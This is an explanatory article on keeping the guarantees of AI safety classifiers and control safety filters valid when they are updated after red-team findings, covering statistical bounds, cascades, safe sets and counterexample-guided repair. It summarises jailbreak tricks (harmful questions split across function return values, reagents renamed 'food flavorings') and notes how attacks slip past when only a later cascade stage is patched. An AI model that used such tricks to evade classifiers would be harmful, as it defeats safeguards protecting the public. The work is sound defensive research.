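# Updating deployed safety classifiers from adversarial findings without losing guarantees

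## What does a safety classifier guarantee, and what does an update change?

A safety classifier, which some sources call a guardrail, is a model or rule that labels an AI system's input, output or action as admitted or blocked. Companies put these classifiers around language models so that a request for weapons instructions, for example, goes unanswered even if the model would comply. No classifier catches everything, so companies also employ red teams, people who attack the system to find what gets through, and then change the classifier to block it. Each change produces a different classifier, so results proved or measured for the old one may not hold for the new one.

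### A classifier for a language model, a filter for a car

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a system of this kind called Constitutional Classifiers. It trained the classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a list of written rules that allow, for example, help with college chemistry homework but not with making banned chemicals. In the first generation, one classifier read the user's prompt and another read the model's answer. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%.

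Further attacks exposed a weakness in that division of labour. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes prompts that hid pieces of a harmful question in a codebase, as the return values of functions, and told the model to put them together. Other prompts made the model refer to reagents as "food flavorings", so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the question. Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt.

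The equivalent in control engineering is the safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action and overrides it if the system could not stay safe afterwards. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* with a small simulated car on a race track. The car must stay between the track boundaries at a speed of 0.1 to 1.5 metres per second, and it can brake or accelerate by at most 1 metre per second squared. An ordinary controller drives the car, and the filter adds a monitor that checks each proposed action, a fallback policy that keeps the car safe, and a scheme for overriding the controller when an action fails the check. Filters of this type have also been flown on aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes one for the VISTA F-16 jet that blends the operator's commands with those of a backup controller and gives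 the backup full control only at the edge of the safe region.

A classifier and a filter each have an admissible set, which is everything they let through. If a classifier gives each input x a score s(x) and blocks at or above a threshold τ, its admissible set is all x with s(x) < τ. A filter's admissible set is all state-action pairs that it passes without an override. Two classifiers with the same admissible set are equivalent for safety, even if their weights are quite different. The filter's task is harder in one respect, because an action it allows now can limit the safe actions available later. A car that has entered a bend too fast may have no safe action left, whereas a classifier that admits one bad prompt can still block the next one.

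### Four parts, three kinds

A guarantee about either component consists of a property, a version of the model, a set or distribution of inputs, and evidence that the property holds. "The classifier is 99.9% safe" is not a guarantee in this sense because it omits the version, the inputs and the evidence. In *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, Bertolino and Strigini (1996) define a program's failure probability as the chance that it fails on an input drawn at random from a specified distribution, so the same program can have a different failure probability under a different distribution.

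The most important properties of a classifier are its two error rates. The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that it admits, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless inputs that it blocks. Operators could bring either rate to zero by blocking everything or nothing, so they usually fix one and try to improve the other. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then had red teams look for misses. Their final version flagged 0.05% of production queries over a month. That figure is close to the false-block rate if nearly all of the traffic was harmless, though it also includes any attacks that the classifier caught.

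Three kinds of guarantee recur in the literature.

A region guarantee is a proof that the classifier behaves as specified on every input in a stated set. For text, the set is hard to state because nobody can write down all harmful prompts. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins and Ekka, 2026) instead defines the set using the vector of numbers that the network computes just before its final step. That step takes a weighted sum of the vector and converts it to a harm score between 0 and 1. The paper draws a box around the vectors of known harmful prompts. Since the score can only rise when the weighted sum rises, the lowest score in the box is at the corner where each coordinate with a positive weight takes its smallest value and each coordinate with a negative weight takes its largest. If that corner still scores as harmful, so does everything else in the box, and the proof takes one pass through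 the coordinates.

They tested this on three toxicity classifiers they had built from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Every box contained a point that the classifier would admit, even though the classifiers scored well on the usual tests. Such a point is a vector that possibly no prompt produces, so it is weaker evidence of danger than a prompt that a red team has typed in. The stated set is also tied to one version of the classifier, because retraining moves the vectors and someone then has to redraw the box.

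A statistical guarantee is a bound on an error rate, at a stated confidence, for inputs drawn from a stated distribution. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the common form, in which the rate of missed attacks is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the labelled examples on which the operator tests the classifier. The δ accounts for the risk that those examples happen to be unusually easy. When the classifier gives a score, the operator usually tries thresholds on held-out examples and keeps the most permissive one that passes a statistical test.

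The last kind of guarantee, used for controllers, is that the system can always stay in a safe set. This set can't include every state in which the car currently obeys its limits, because a collision may already be unavoidable. For example, a car half a metre from a wall and heading straight at it at 1.5 metres per second may obey every limit. With full braking it still hits the wall at about 1.1 metres per second, and the 0.4 seconds that remain are too short to turn away at the permitted turn rate. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that, in general, no permitted control law can keep a system within its constraints from every state that currently meets them. Engineers therefore look for a controlled invariant set, in which every state has some allowed action that keeps the system in the set. If the car starts in such a set, and the filter rejects every action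 that would take it out, the fallback is always available. The proof is for a particular model of the car's motion and particular limits on its brakes and steering.

### Three thousand tests without a miss

Statistical guarantees are the kind that most operators of language-model classifiers could obtain today, and the simplest of them needs only a line of algebra. Suppose that an operator draws n harmful inputs independently from some distribution, runs them through the classifier, and sees no misses. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

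(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero, as a reminder that zero complications in a series of operations does not mean zero risk. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for small clinical trials.

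Suppose version 1 of a classifier blocks all 3,000 harmful prompts drawn at random from a large pool of harmful prompts that users have sent in the past. The rule gives 3/3,000, so with 95% confidence, version 1 misses at most 0.1% of the harmful prompts in that pool. If the true miss rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty tests of this size would find no misses. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the bound rises to about 0.15%.

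The same test data can support a stronger or weaker guarantee, depending on the bound used. The standard bound in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) is the observed error plus √(ln(2/δ)/2n), which works for any error measure between 0 and 1. With no errors in 3,000 tests and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 2.5%. The rule of three gives about 0.1%, roughly twenty-five times lower, because it relies on every test being either a hit or a miss.

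It also matters whether the test prompts are independent, because 3,000 prompts written from 30 templates are not equivalent to 3,000 separate draws. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier results in which small departures from independence significantly affected the reliability that testers could claim.

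### Then the red team finds something

A red team then tests version 1 and finds that it lets through every harmful request hidden in function return values, the trick from the Anthropic case. Does this mean the 0.1% figure was wrong?

The red team's finding does not necessarily contradict the bound, which concerns the share of misses among prompts from the pool, where the family may be very rare. If one harmful prompt in 10,000 in the pool uses the trick, a random sample of 3,000 will contain none of them about 74% of the time. If the pool has no such prompts, sampling from it will never find one. One of the pessimistic explanations that *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives for a long run of passed tests is that the procedure generating the test cases may never produce inputs from the region where the system fails. The red team searched for failures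 instead of sampling, and a search can find a failure however rare it is in ordinary traffic.

Both results can be correct because they address different questions. An operator worried about deliberate attackers has more reason to care about the second, because an attacker who knows the trick will use it in every prompt, and version 1's miss rate on those prompts is 100%.

The operator repairs the classifier, and version 2 blocks the whole family. The 0.1% bound still applies only to version 1, because the 3,000 tests were run on that version. The repair may have shifted scores elsewhere, and if version 2 now misses one in 200 of the ordinary harmful prompts, the old results would not show it. Bertolino and Strigini describe the normal practice for highly critical software: after a fix, testing restarts from scratch, because fixes improve reliability on average but nobody can be sure that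 a particular one did. Rerunning the same 3,000 prompts on version 2 would give a valid new bound, provided that nobody had used them to build or choose version 2.

In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how unreliable a replacement system could be when an assessor believes, but isn't certain, that it is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old system's failure probability is known to be pA, and the assessor has confidence c that the new system is no worse. In the worst case, the new system's expected failure probability is 1 − (1 − pA)c. If pA is 0.1%, this is 5.1% at 95% confidence and 1.1% at 99%. Nearly all of it comes from the small chance that the repair made the system worse, because the assessor has set no limit on how much worse. This is very pessimistic for a minor patch, but an operator who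 wants to claim less than 5% still needs further evidence, such as tests of version 2 or a reason why the patch cannot have affected anything else.

Restarting the count after a fix may be too generous. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep counting the failure and assume that the fix changed nothing. In their example, the goal is a 99% probability that the software handles the next 46 demands correctly. Starting from a uniform prior, this takes 4,602 demands without a failure, but 9,229 in total if one of them fails. If the failure comes at demand 1,000, a tester who restarts the count needs 4,602 more successes, while one who keeps the failure needs 8,229 more. However, the calculation assumes that failures turn up in random operation. A red team searches for failures deliberately, so adding one it found to the 3,000 tests as number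 3,001 would mix two kinds of evidence.

Cunningham and colleagues red-teamed each new version of their system. Attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities (attacks that drew usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions) in 695,000 queries against the old design, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The rate fell by about half, but the numbers are small. At the old rate, attackers would find about four in 226,000 queries on average, and if finds were independent, they would find two or fewer by chance about one time in five. The time attackers needed is some further evidence that the exchange classifier is harder to break. The one attack on it that worked for all eight questions took 100 hours, while the four on the old design took an average of 27.

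### Ways to change a classifier

What an operator has to re-establish depends on what the update touched. There are five common ways to close a hole like the one above:

- Add a rule, such as blocking any prompt that asks the model to assemble text from function return values. The classifier itself stays as it was, and the rule can only remove things from the admissible set. An update of which this is true is a tightening.
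- Move the threshold. The scores stay the same, so one of the two admissible sets always contains the other. Lowering τ blocks more, including more harmless inputs.
- Add a second classifier. Here the effect depends on how the two combine. If either can block, the admissible set shrinks. In Anthropic's two-stage version the first classifier only escalates, about 10% of traffic, and the second decides, so the pair admits much that the first one flagged.
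- Edit weights, that is, change some of the numbers inside the network so as to correct particular inputs. Without special precautions, the same numbers also affect the scores of unrelated inputs.
- Retrain, with the new attacks among the training examples or from a newer base model. Cunningham and colleagues moved from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5 between versions. Nothing in ordinary retraining ties the new admissible set to the old one.

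An operator who uses a general language model as the judge can also rewrite its prompt. This leaves the weights unchanged, but *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* points out that prompts, unlike thresholds, have no natural order. A prompt that sounds stricter may well allow something the old one blocked, and in this respect changing the prompt is more like retraining than like changing the threshold.

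A guarantee can also no longer be supported even though the classifier hasn't changed, because of distribution shift, which is a difference between the inputs used to establish the guarantee and the inputs that now arrive. In the running example, this happens as soon as people learn about the function trick and prompts that were rare in the pool become common in the traffic.

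## Does a filter that only blocks more keep its earlier guarantees?

Suppose that the operator in the running example keeps version 1 and adds the rule against assembling text from function return values. Version 2, the combination, admits a prompt only if version 1 admits it and the rule does not match. Call the two admissible sets A₁ and A₂. Since A₂ ⊆ A₁, the update is a tightening. For any distribution D of harmful inputs, a version's miss rate is the probability of drawing an input from its admissible set, and a subset is never more probable than the set that contains it:

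miss rate of version 2 = D(A₂) ≤ D(A₁) = miss rate of version 1.

The proof needs no test data and holds for any D, whether it is the pool of past prompts, a red team's collection or a single prompt. The 0.1% bound that 3,000 clean tests gave for version 1 therefore holds for version 2 at the same 95% confidence, without new tests. In the formula of Littlewood and colleagues, a tightening raises c, the confidence that the new version is no worse, to 1, so the formula gives the old 0.1% instead of 5.1%.

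If version 1 provably blocks everything in some region, a version that only blocks more will too. But the new version may block inputs that version 1 provably admits, such as those on a list of approved chemistry questions, so a guarantee of admission doesn't carry over.

The inequality compares two versions on the same inputs, so version 1's miss rate on one set of prompts does not limit version 2's miss rate on another. Suppose version 1 misses 1% of the harmful prompts that arrive in March, and every missed prompt uses the function trick. The operator adds the rule in April. Attackers then find another trick that gets past version 2, and by May they use it in 20% of their attempts. Version 2 now misses 20% of harmful prompts, twenty times version 1's rate in March. This is consistent with the proof, because version 1 would also have missed at least 20% of May's prompts.

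The argument also assumes that the system doesn't replace a blocked answer, but some systems generate new answers until one passes. Suppose that 2 in 100 draft answers are harmful, and that the classifier admits one of those 2 and all 98 harmless ones. About 1% of the answers that users receive are then harmful. If a patch blocks half of the harmless drafts and no more of the harmful ones, 1 in 50 admitted drafts is harmful. Users then receive harmful answers about twice as often, even though the miss rate is still 50%.

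### Twenty small patches

For harmless inputs the same inequality works against the operator. Whatever version 1 blocked by mistake, version 2 blocks too, and each patch can add mistakes of its own. If the original false-block rate is F₀ and patch i blocks at most fᵢ of harmless traffic in addition, then after k patches

F ≤ F₀ + f₁ + … + fₖ.

If a filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests and each of 20 patches blocks at most another 0.1%, the patched filter wrongly blocks at most 0.5% + 20 × 0.1% = 2.5%. For a service with a million harmless requests a day, the number wrongly blocked could rise from 5,000 to 25,000.

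The rate reaches the limit when the patches block separate parts of the traffic. If all twenty block the same requests, it is only 0.6%. If they block requests independently of one another, it is 2.47%, just below the limit. These figures are calculated, not measured on a deployed system, but they show why reviewing patches one at a time is not enough. An extra 0.1% equals the whole refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues allowed on WildChat, even though it seems negligible to a reviewer. The total is easy to measure because most traffic is harmless, so the operator can run the current version on a fresh sample and count the requests it blocks.

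An operator who allows only tightenings can measure the damage but can't undo it. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where a crude first patch is tempting. Asking a model how to serve the dish in a photograph is harmless if the food is fresh and harmful if it is spoiled, but asking for a description of the spoiled dish is harmless. Suppose an operator discovers the harmful request and responds by blocking every request that comes with a picture of spoiled food. A year later, the operator has a classifier that uses both the picture and the question. If every update must be a tightening, the crude rule has to stay, and people who ask for a description are still refused.

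Removing the rule loosens the filter. If the new admissible set contains the old one, the false-block rate cannot rise on any distribution of harmless inputs, and the miss rate cannot fall on any distribution of harmful ones. An earlier bound on false blocks therefore still holds, but an earlier bound on misses may no longer hold.

It lapses only in part, though. For any update at all, whether it tightens, loosens or does both,

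new miss rate = old miss rate − D(newly blocked) + D(newly admitted).

An operator who wants to drop the spoiled-food rule therefore needs evidence about the harmful prompts that only this rule blocks. If they make up at most 0.2% of the pool of harmful prompts, dropping the rule can raise the miss rate on that pool by at most 0.2 percentage points.

### Which updates qualify

Lowering the blocking threshold tightens the filter, provided the scores don't change. How many more harmless prompts it blocks depends on how well the scores separate harmful from harmless. Zhang and colleagues tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on benchmarks other than the one used to train them. The probability that a harmful prompt scored above a harmless one fell to between 0.48 and 0.67, where 0.5 is no better than chance. If a score is unrelated to harm, a threshold low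 enough to catch half of the remaining harmful prompts also blocks half of the remaining harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that a new threshold can't fix a score that ranks prompts badly.

Blocking whatever either the old or the new classifier blocks is also a tightening. The combination admits A₁ ∩ A₂, which is a subset of A₁ whatever the new classifier admits. Retraining alone is generally not a tightening, so running the old model beside the new one is a simple way to keep the old bound on misses. The operator needs compute for a second model, and the combination makes the false blocks of both.

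When developers announce an update, they seldom make clear whether it only blocks more. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it can "rapidly update" its monitors and filters against prompt injections, which are malicious instructions that an attacker plants in a web page or other content for the agent to read. Adding a known attack to a blocklist only blocks more, but retraining a monitor on that attack might make it admit something it used to block.

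### Patching the wrong stage

Many deployed systems are cascades like Anthropic's two-stage one, in which a first classifier that uses little compute passes on only the requests it flags. This can save a lot of compute. On one open vision-language model, Zhang and colleagues measured 0.23 milliseconds per request for a probe and 96 milliseconds for a separate safety check by the model itself.

If the system blocks only what both stages flag, it admits everything that either stage admits. Suppose the first stage admits 2% of harmful prompts and the second admits 3% of those it sees. The cascade then misses 2% + 0.98 × 3%, or about 4.9%. If a patch only makes the second stage block more, the cascade's miss rate cannot rise. But even a perfect second stage leaves a 2% miss rate, because those prompts never reach it. If the function trick gets past the first stage, training the second on thousands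 of examples of it will not stop the attack. Tests after a patch should therefore run the red team's prompts through the entire cascade, because testing the patched stage alone would suggest that the attack had been stopped.

A more suspicious first stage misses less, but it can forward so much traffic that the cascade saves little. *WebOverlay* (2026) reports this problem in a cascade for finding pop-ups on web pages, a non-safety task with the same structure. On 2,364 pages, a first stage that kept every pop-up forwarded 98.9% of the traffic. Halving the traffic to the second stage meant permanently losing about a third of the pop-ups. The paper recommends running the second-stage model on everything when a miss would be serious.

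Some cascades let the first stage block as well as admit. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes one with two thresholds, where a probe decides the clear cases and a prompted language model handles the scores in between. Lowering either threshold can only add blocks, if the second stage stays the same. Widening the band in both directions can also remove blocks, because it raises the upper threshold. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) considers a cascade that escalates every input scoring within δ of 0.5, and reports that a larger δ costs more and lowers the miss rate. With δ = 0.1, a prompt that scores 0.65 is blocked outright, but with δ = 0.2 it goes to the second stage, which may admit it. A specific attack that used to fail may therefore succeed even though the average miss rate falls. After such a change, a bound on the average miss rate needs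 fresh evidence, and a guarantee about particular inputs no longer holds.

### A filter with no moves left

A car, unlike a chatbot, keeps moving when its safety filter blocks an action, so the filter has to substitute another. Removing states from the filter's safe set can therefore make the system unsafe, even though the change seems cautious.

As an example, suppose a system has three states, s, a and b. From s it must move to a or b, but it can stay at either of those once it gets there. The set {s, a} is controlled invariant because the system can move from s to a and stay there. The set {s, b} is controlled invariant for the same reason.

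Suppose one team builds a filter for {s, a}, another builds one for {s, b}, and the operator, to be safe, blocks whatever either filter blocks. The combined filter allows only the intersection, {s}. At s, the first filter blocks the move to b and the second blocks the move to a. No action remains, so {s} is not controlled invariant, even though each filter was sound by itself. The same happens if the operator has only the filter for {s, a} and a red-team finding shows that a is unsafe, because deleting a also leaves {s}.

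*Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) describes a vehicle driving towards the corner where two walls meet. The vehicle can accelerate by at most 1 unit along its path and 1 unit across it. Suppose the walls meet at a right angle and the vehicle is a quarter of a unit from the corner, heading straight for it at speed 1. It can just avoid the left-hand wall by braking and swerving right, or the right-hand wall by braking and swerving left. A filter for either wall alone would therefore accept this state. But no permitted acceleration satisfies both filters, and braking in a straight line takes half a unit, twice the distance available.

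Engineers can check for such conflicts before deployment. *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (2022) describes an algorithm that runs once and checks whether every state in the intersection has a control that meets all the safety conditions. If every state passes, the intersection is invariant.

### Recomputing the safe set

*SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) notes that the union of controlled invariant sets is itself controlled invariant, which is not generally true of their intersection. Every state in the union belongs to one of the sets, and the action that keeps the system in that set also keeps it in the union. It follows, as *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) explains, that there is a single largest controlled invariant set, which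 contains all the others. After a finding, the operator should compute this set.

With finitely many states the computation is simple:

1. Start with every state that still counts as safe, leaving out the ones that the red team has found.
2. Delete each state from which no permitted action leads to a remaining state.
3. Repeat until a pass deletes nothing.

The result is controlled invariant because every state in it has an action that leads to another state in it. It is also the largest such set, because every state in a controlled invariant subset has an action that stays within that subset, so no pass can be the first to delete one of the subset's states.

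In the example, the operator starts with {s, a, b} and removes a. State s can still move to b, and b can stay where it is, so the operator removes nothing else and the result is {s, b}. If the operator starts from the old filter's set {s, a} instead, removing a leaves s with no state to move to, so the next pass removes s and the result is the empty set. This happens even though moving from s to b is safe, because the old filter's set never included b.

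A car's position and speed vary continuously, so its states can't be listed one by one. *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2023) works with collections of boxes at a chosen precision and proves that the deletion still ends after finitely many passes, though it may leave nothing. Wang and colleagues describe a numerical version, in which each state's value is the smaller of its own margin to failure and the best value it can reach in one step. A state is safe if its value is not negative. They recommend solving this on a grid only for systems with few dimensions.

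Since a full recomputation takes a lot of computation, engineers often start from the previous solution. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) proves that starting this way never labels an unsafe state safe, but may label safe states unsafe. The result is exact if the old solution was nowhere more pessimistic than the correct new one. Of the two starting points above, {s, a, b} meets this condition, but {s, a} doesn't because it leaves out b.

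The operator also has to consider the system's state when the update arrives, because an invariance proof covers only systems that start inside the set. If a machine is in state a when the operator installs the filter for {s, b}, it is outside the set and has no move into it, so it needs a separate rescue plan.

### Keeping the fallback

Removing states from the safe set means recomputing it, but an operator can often forbid individual actions without recomputing the set. If an update never forbids the fallback's action, and the states the fallback relies on are still safe, the old proof holds even if the filter blocks every other action.

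The fallback can go out of date. The safety theorem in *Human-AI Safety* (2024) holds for any fallback policy, as long as the monitor correctly predicts whether that policy will keep the system safe. A poor fallback only confines the system to a smaller set of states. The filter for {s, a} had the fallback "go to a and stay". Once a is unsafe, a correct monitor predicts that this fallback will fail from every state, so the filter has no safe set. Changing the fallback to "go to b and stay" gives the safe set {s, b}.

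Filters that compute a correction at every moment, without a stored fallback, face a similar problem. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for drones and model cars that keeps several candidate models of the vehicle's dynamics and allows only commands that meet the safety condition under all of them. Adding a candidate can rule out commands but never allow new ones. The paper's safety theorem assumes that at least one command is left at every step, and a long series of additions could break that assumption.

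If the fallback is sound and the filter's assumptions hold, making the filter stricter reduces performance and nothing else. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) simulated a race car with a strict filter, which let the safety margin shrink by at most 8% per time step, and a permissive one, which allowed 55%. In 60 laps each, the car never crashed with either filter and crashed in 45 laps without one. The strict filter added one second to a lap of about 30 seconds. They then lowered the track's friction without updating the filters, which invalidated both proofs. The car crashed in 10 of 60 laps with the permissive filter and in none with the strict one. The strict filter no longer had a guarantee, but its wider margin happened to be enough. Borquez and Fisac describe the experiments as preliminary.

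Language-model classifiers have so far avoided most of this because they can fall back on refusal, which is nearly always available and nearly always safe. Refusal is less safe once the model acts in the world. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that most guardrails for AI agents only detect and block a dangerous action, without providing an alternative. If an agent refuses to steer while a car approaches an obstacle at speed, the refusal causes the accident. Or suppose an agent has cancelled a traveller's old flight and is about to book the new one when its operator installs a rule against payments to unfamiliar merchants. If the rule blocks the booking, the traveller is left without a flight, even though a rule that only blocks more payments can't raise the classifier's miss rate on harmful ones.

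## How can counterexamples lead to a verified filter?

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis aims to eliminate every failure on a stated set of inputs, whereas a patch fixes only a failure that somebody has already found. A learner proposes a filter, and a verifier tries to prove that the filter meets its specification on the whole set. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the learner uses it to propose a better filter, and the process repeats.

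The aim is to establish a statement of the form

∃θ ∀x ∈ X: φ(θ, x),

or in words, there are parameters θ such that the property φ holds for every input x in the set X. For a classifier, θ could be its threshold or its weights, and φ could require it to block x whenever x is harmful. X usually has too many inputs to check one at a time, so the method works from a short list of counterexamples:

1. Find parameters that satisfy the property on every input on the list, which is empty at first.
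2. Have the verifier search X for an input on which a filter with these parameters violates the property.
3. If the verifier finds one, add it to the list and go back to step 1. If it proves that X contains none, stop.

The loop can also stop at step 1 if no parameters satisfy the property on the listed inputs. In that case, none can satisfy it on all of X, and the operator needs a different kind of filter.

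*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) traces the method to program synthesis. In Solar-Lezama and colleagues' work (2006), a programmer writes a "sketch", a program with gaps, and supplies a reference program with the intended behaviour. The computer then looks for a way to fill the gaps so that the two programs always agree. Clarke and colleagues had published a related loop in 2000, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, for checking a system using a simplified model. If the check reports an error that the real system cannot make, the tool uses that counterexample to add detail to the model, leaves the system unchanged, and checks again.

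### Nine counterexamples or six hundred

The number of rounds the loop takes depends on the learner. Suppose a classifier gives prompts whole-number scores and blocks those that score at or above a threshold. The candidate thresholds are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and exactly one of them blocks every harmful prompt in X and admits every harmless one. The threshold is too high if a harmful prompt gets through, and it is too low if the classifier blocks a harmless one.

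A learner that always proposes the middle remaining candidate eliminates at least half of the candidates with each counterexample. At most 500 remain after the first counterexample, 250 after the second, and only the right threshold after the ninth. Learning theorists call a limit like this a mistake bound. The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates, and a million would need only ten more counterexamples.

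A more cautious learner starts at 1,000 and lowers the threshold only as far as each counterexample requires. If the right threshold is 400, and the verifier happens to return harmful prompts that score 999, 998, 997 and so on, this learner needs 600 counterexamples. However, each of its updates tightens the filter, so if the operator deploys every version along the way, bounds on the miss rate carry over from one version to the next. The halving learner lacks this advantage because it sometimes raises the threshold.

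Both learners rely on correct labels. If a reviewer labels one harmless prompt as harmful, the halving learner may discard the right threshold and never return to it. Jha and Seshia note that formal synthesis typically assumes correct labels, whereas ordinary machine learning tolerates some noise.

The loop always ends if there are finitely many candidates, because each counterexample rules out at least the candidate the learner just proposed. But a neural network's weights are continuous, so there are infinitely many candidate networks.

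### Loops that never end

*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) gives an example of an endless repair loop with only one parameter. It amounts to finding the smallest safety margin for a car, θ metres, that covers every braking error x between 0 and 1 metre. The answer is 1 metre.

The loop starts with a margin of θ = 0. The verifier returns a braking error of 1/6 metre, so the learner raises the margin to 1/6. The verifier then returns 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on. Each error exceeds the current margin, but the errors approach 1/2 metre without reaching it, so the loop runs forever and the margin never gets there either.

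One way to avoid this is to have the verifier always return the worst violation. It then returns 1 metre in the first round, and the loop ends after one correction. Another is to have the learner add 0.1 metres to whatever each counterexample requires. The margin then grows by more than 0.1 metres per round, so the loop ends within ten rounds, with a margin at most 0.1 metres larger than necessary.

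For some types of model, the process is guaranteed to end if the verifier always returns the worst violation. For a linear model with inputs from a region with flat sides, the worst violation is always at a corner of the region. The region has finitely many corners, and the learner satisfies the property at every corner already on the list, so the verifier can't return the same corner twice. Boetius and colleagues prove that the process also ends for a linear classifier or a single neuron with inputs from a box.

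This covers the final step of Kezins and Ekka's toxicity classifiers. If an operator changes only that step's weights and keeps the boxes fixed, the loop must end, either with a proof or with a list of counterexamples that no weights can satisfy. It may take a very long time, since a box with 20 coordinates has over a million corners.

The theory guarantees less for whole neural networks. If X is unbounded, the loop may never end. In one of the paper's examples, the right value of the parameter is −1, but the loop keeps trying larger and larger positive values. If X is bounded, as in most specifications that people try to verify, Boetius and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that the loop ends. They did prove that whenever it ends, the result is a solution.

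In their experiments, accepting any violation instead of the worst caused no visible problems. They repaired networks for recognising digits and for advising aircraft on avoiding collisions. A verifier that looked for the worst violation usually needed fewer rounds, but each round took so much longer that stopping at the first violation was faster overall in most cases. They saved more time on the digit network by starting with a falsifier, a quick search that can find violations but can't prove that there are none. The falsifier was about ten times faster than the verifier, which they ran only when the falsifier found nothing.

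The loop can also fail to find a solution that exists. Boetius and colleagues studied linear models with one input, where checking the two ends of the input range settles whether a property holds. This let them write the whole problem as a few constraints and solve it without a loop. This direct method finds a solution whenever one exists, and with it 72% of the models met the stricter of two error limits. Two counterexample-guided methods reached 58% and 30%, so even the better loop missed an existing solution for about 14% of all the models.

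### Keeping old counterexamples

The argument that a finite search ends depends on the learner never returning to a candidate it has ruled out. Suppose version 1 of a classifier misses requests hidden in function return values. The operator trains version 2 to catch them, but version 2 misses requests that call reagents "food flavorings". If the operator then trains only on the second trick, the result may be version 1 again. The red team rediscovers the first trick, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely, even though each repair fixed its intended problem.

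Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, describe a less obvious form of this problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. A counterexample is a starting state from which the agent eventually does something unsafe. Checking whether a change has removed the counterexample means simulating the whole run, which is slow. Boetius and Leue therefore propose a safety critic, a learned function that predicts, from a given state, the smallest safety margin during the run that follows.

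The critic can be wrong, so Boetius and Leue's method repairs the critic and the agent in turn. The critic first learns to recognise the known counterexamples, and the agent then changes until the critic rates it as safe on them. In the next round, the critic trains on the changed agent's failures and may stop recognising those of the original agent. The agent can then get a safe rating by returning to its original parameters, and the cycle starts again. To prevent this, Boetius and Leue propose keeping the earlier unsafe runs in the critic's training data. They reported no experiments, so their paper is evidence that the cycle can happen, but not of how often it does.

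### Barrier functions and Hamilton-Jacobi certificates

Control engineers use the loop to find safety certificates, of which two types are common. A safety certificate is a function that gives each state a number, and the number's sign shows whether the state belongs to a controlled invariant set that the filter can rely on.

A barrier function h is zero or positive on the certified states. From each of them, some allowed action must keep the function from falling too far in one step. Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, use a version that allows for disturbances such as gusts of wind:

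h(predicted next state) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(current state) + L·w.

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1, w is the size of the largest disturbance, and L is the steepest rate at which h changes. A disturbance can lower h by at most L·w, so h at the actual next state is at least (1 − γ)·h(current state). This lower bound is never negative, so the system stays in the certified set.

Wang and colleagues compute a Hamilton-Jacobi value function on a grid. Its value at each state is the smallest safety margin the system will have from then on if the controller acts as well as possible. The function certifies the largest safe set, whereas a barrier function only has to certify some controlled invariant set, which may be much smaller.

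Shakhesi and colleagues first fit a quadratic function to randomly chosen states. The verifier then looks for two kinds of mistake: a certified state that breaks the safety limits, and a certified state from which no allowed action meets the inequality. To find the second kind, it computes the best action for the state in the middle of a box of states and checks whether that action works throughout the box. If it doesn't, the verifier splits the box and repeats the check on each part. If a box still fails once it is smaller than a chosen size, the verifier returns its midpoint as a possible counterexample. It may therefore reject a valid function, but it never accepts an invalid one.

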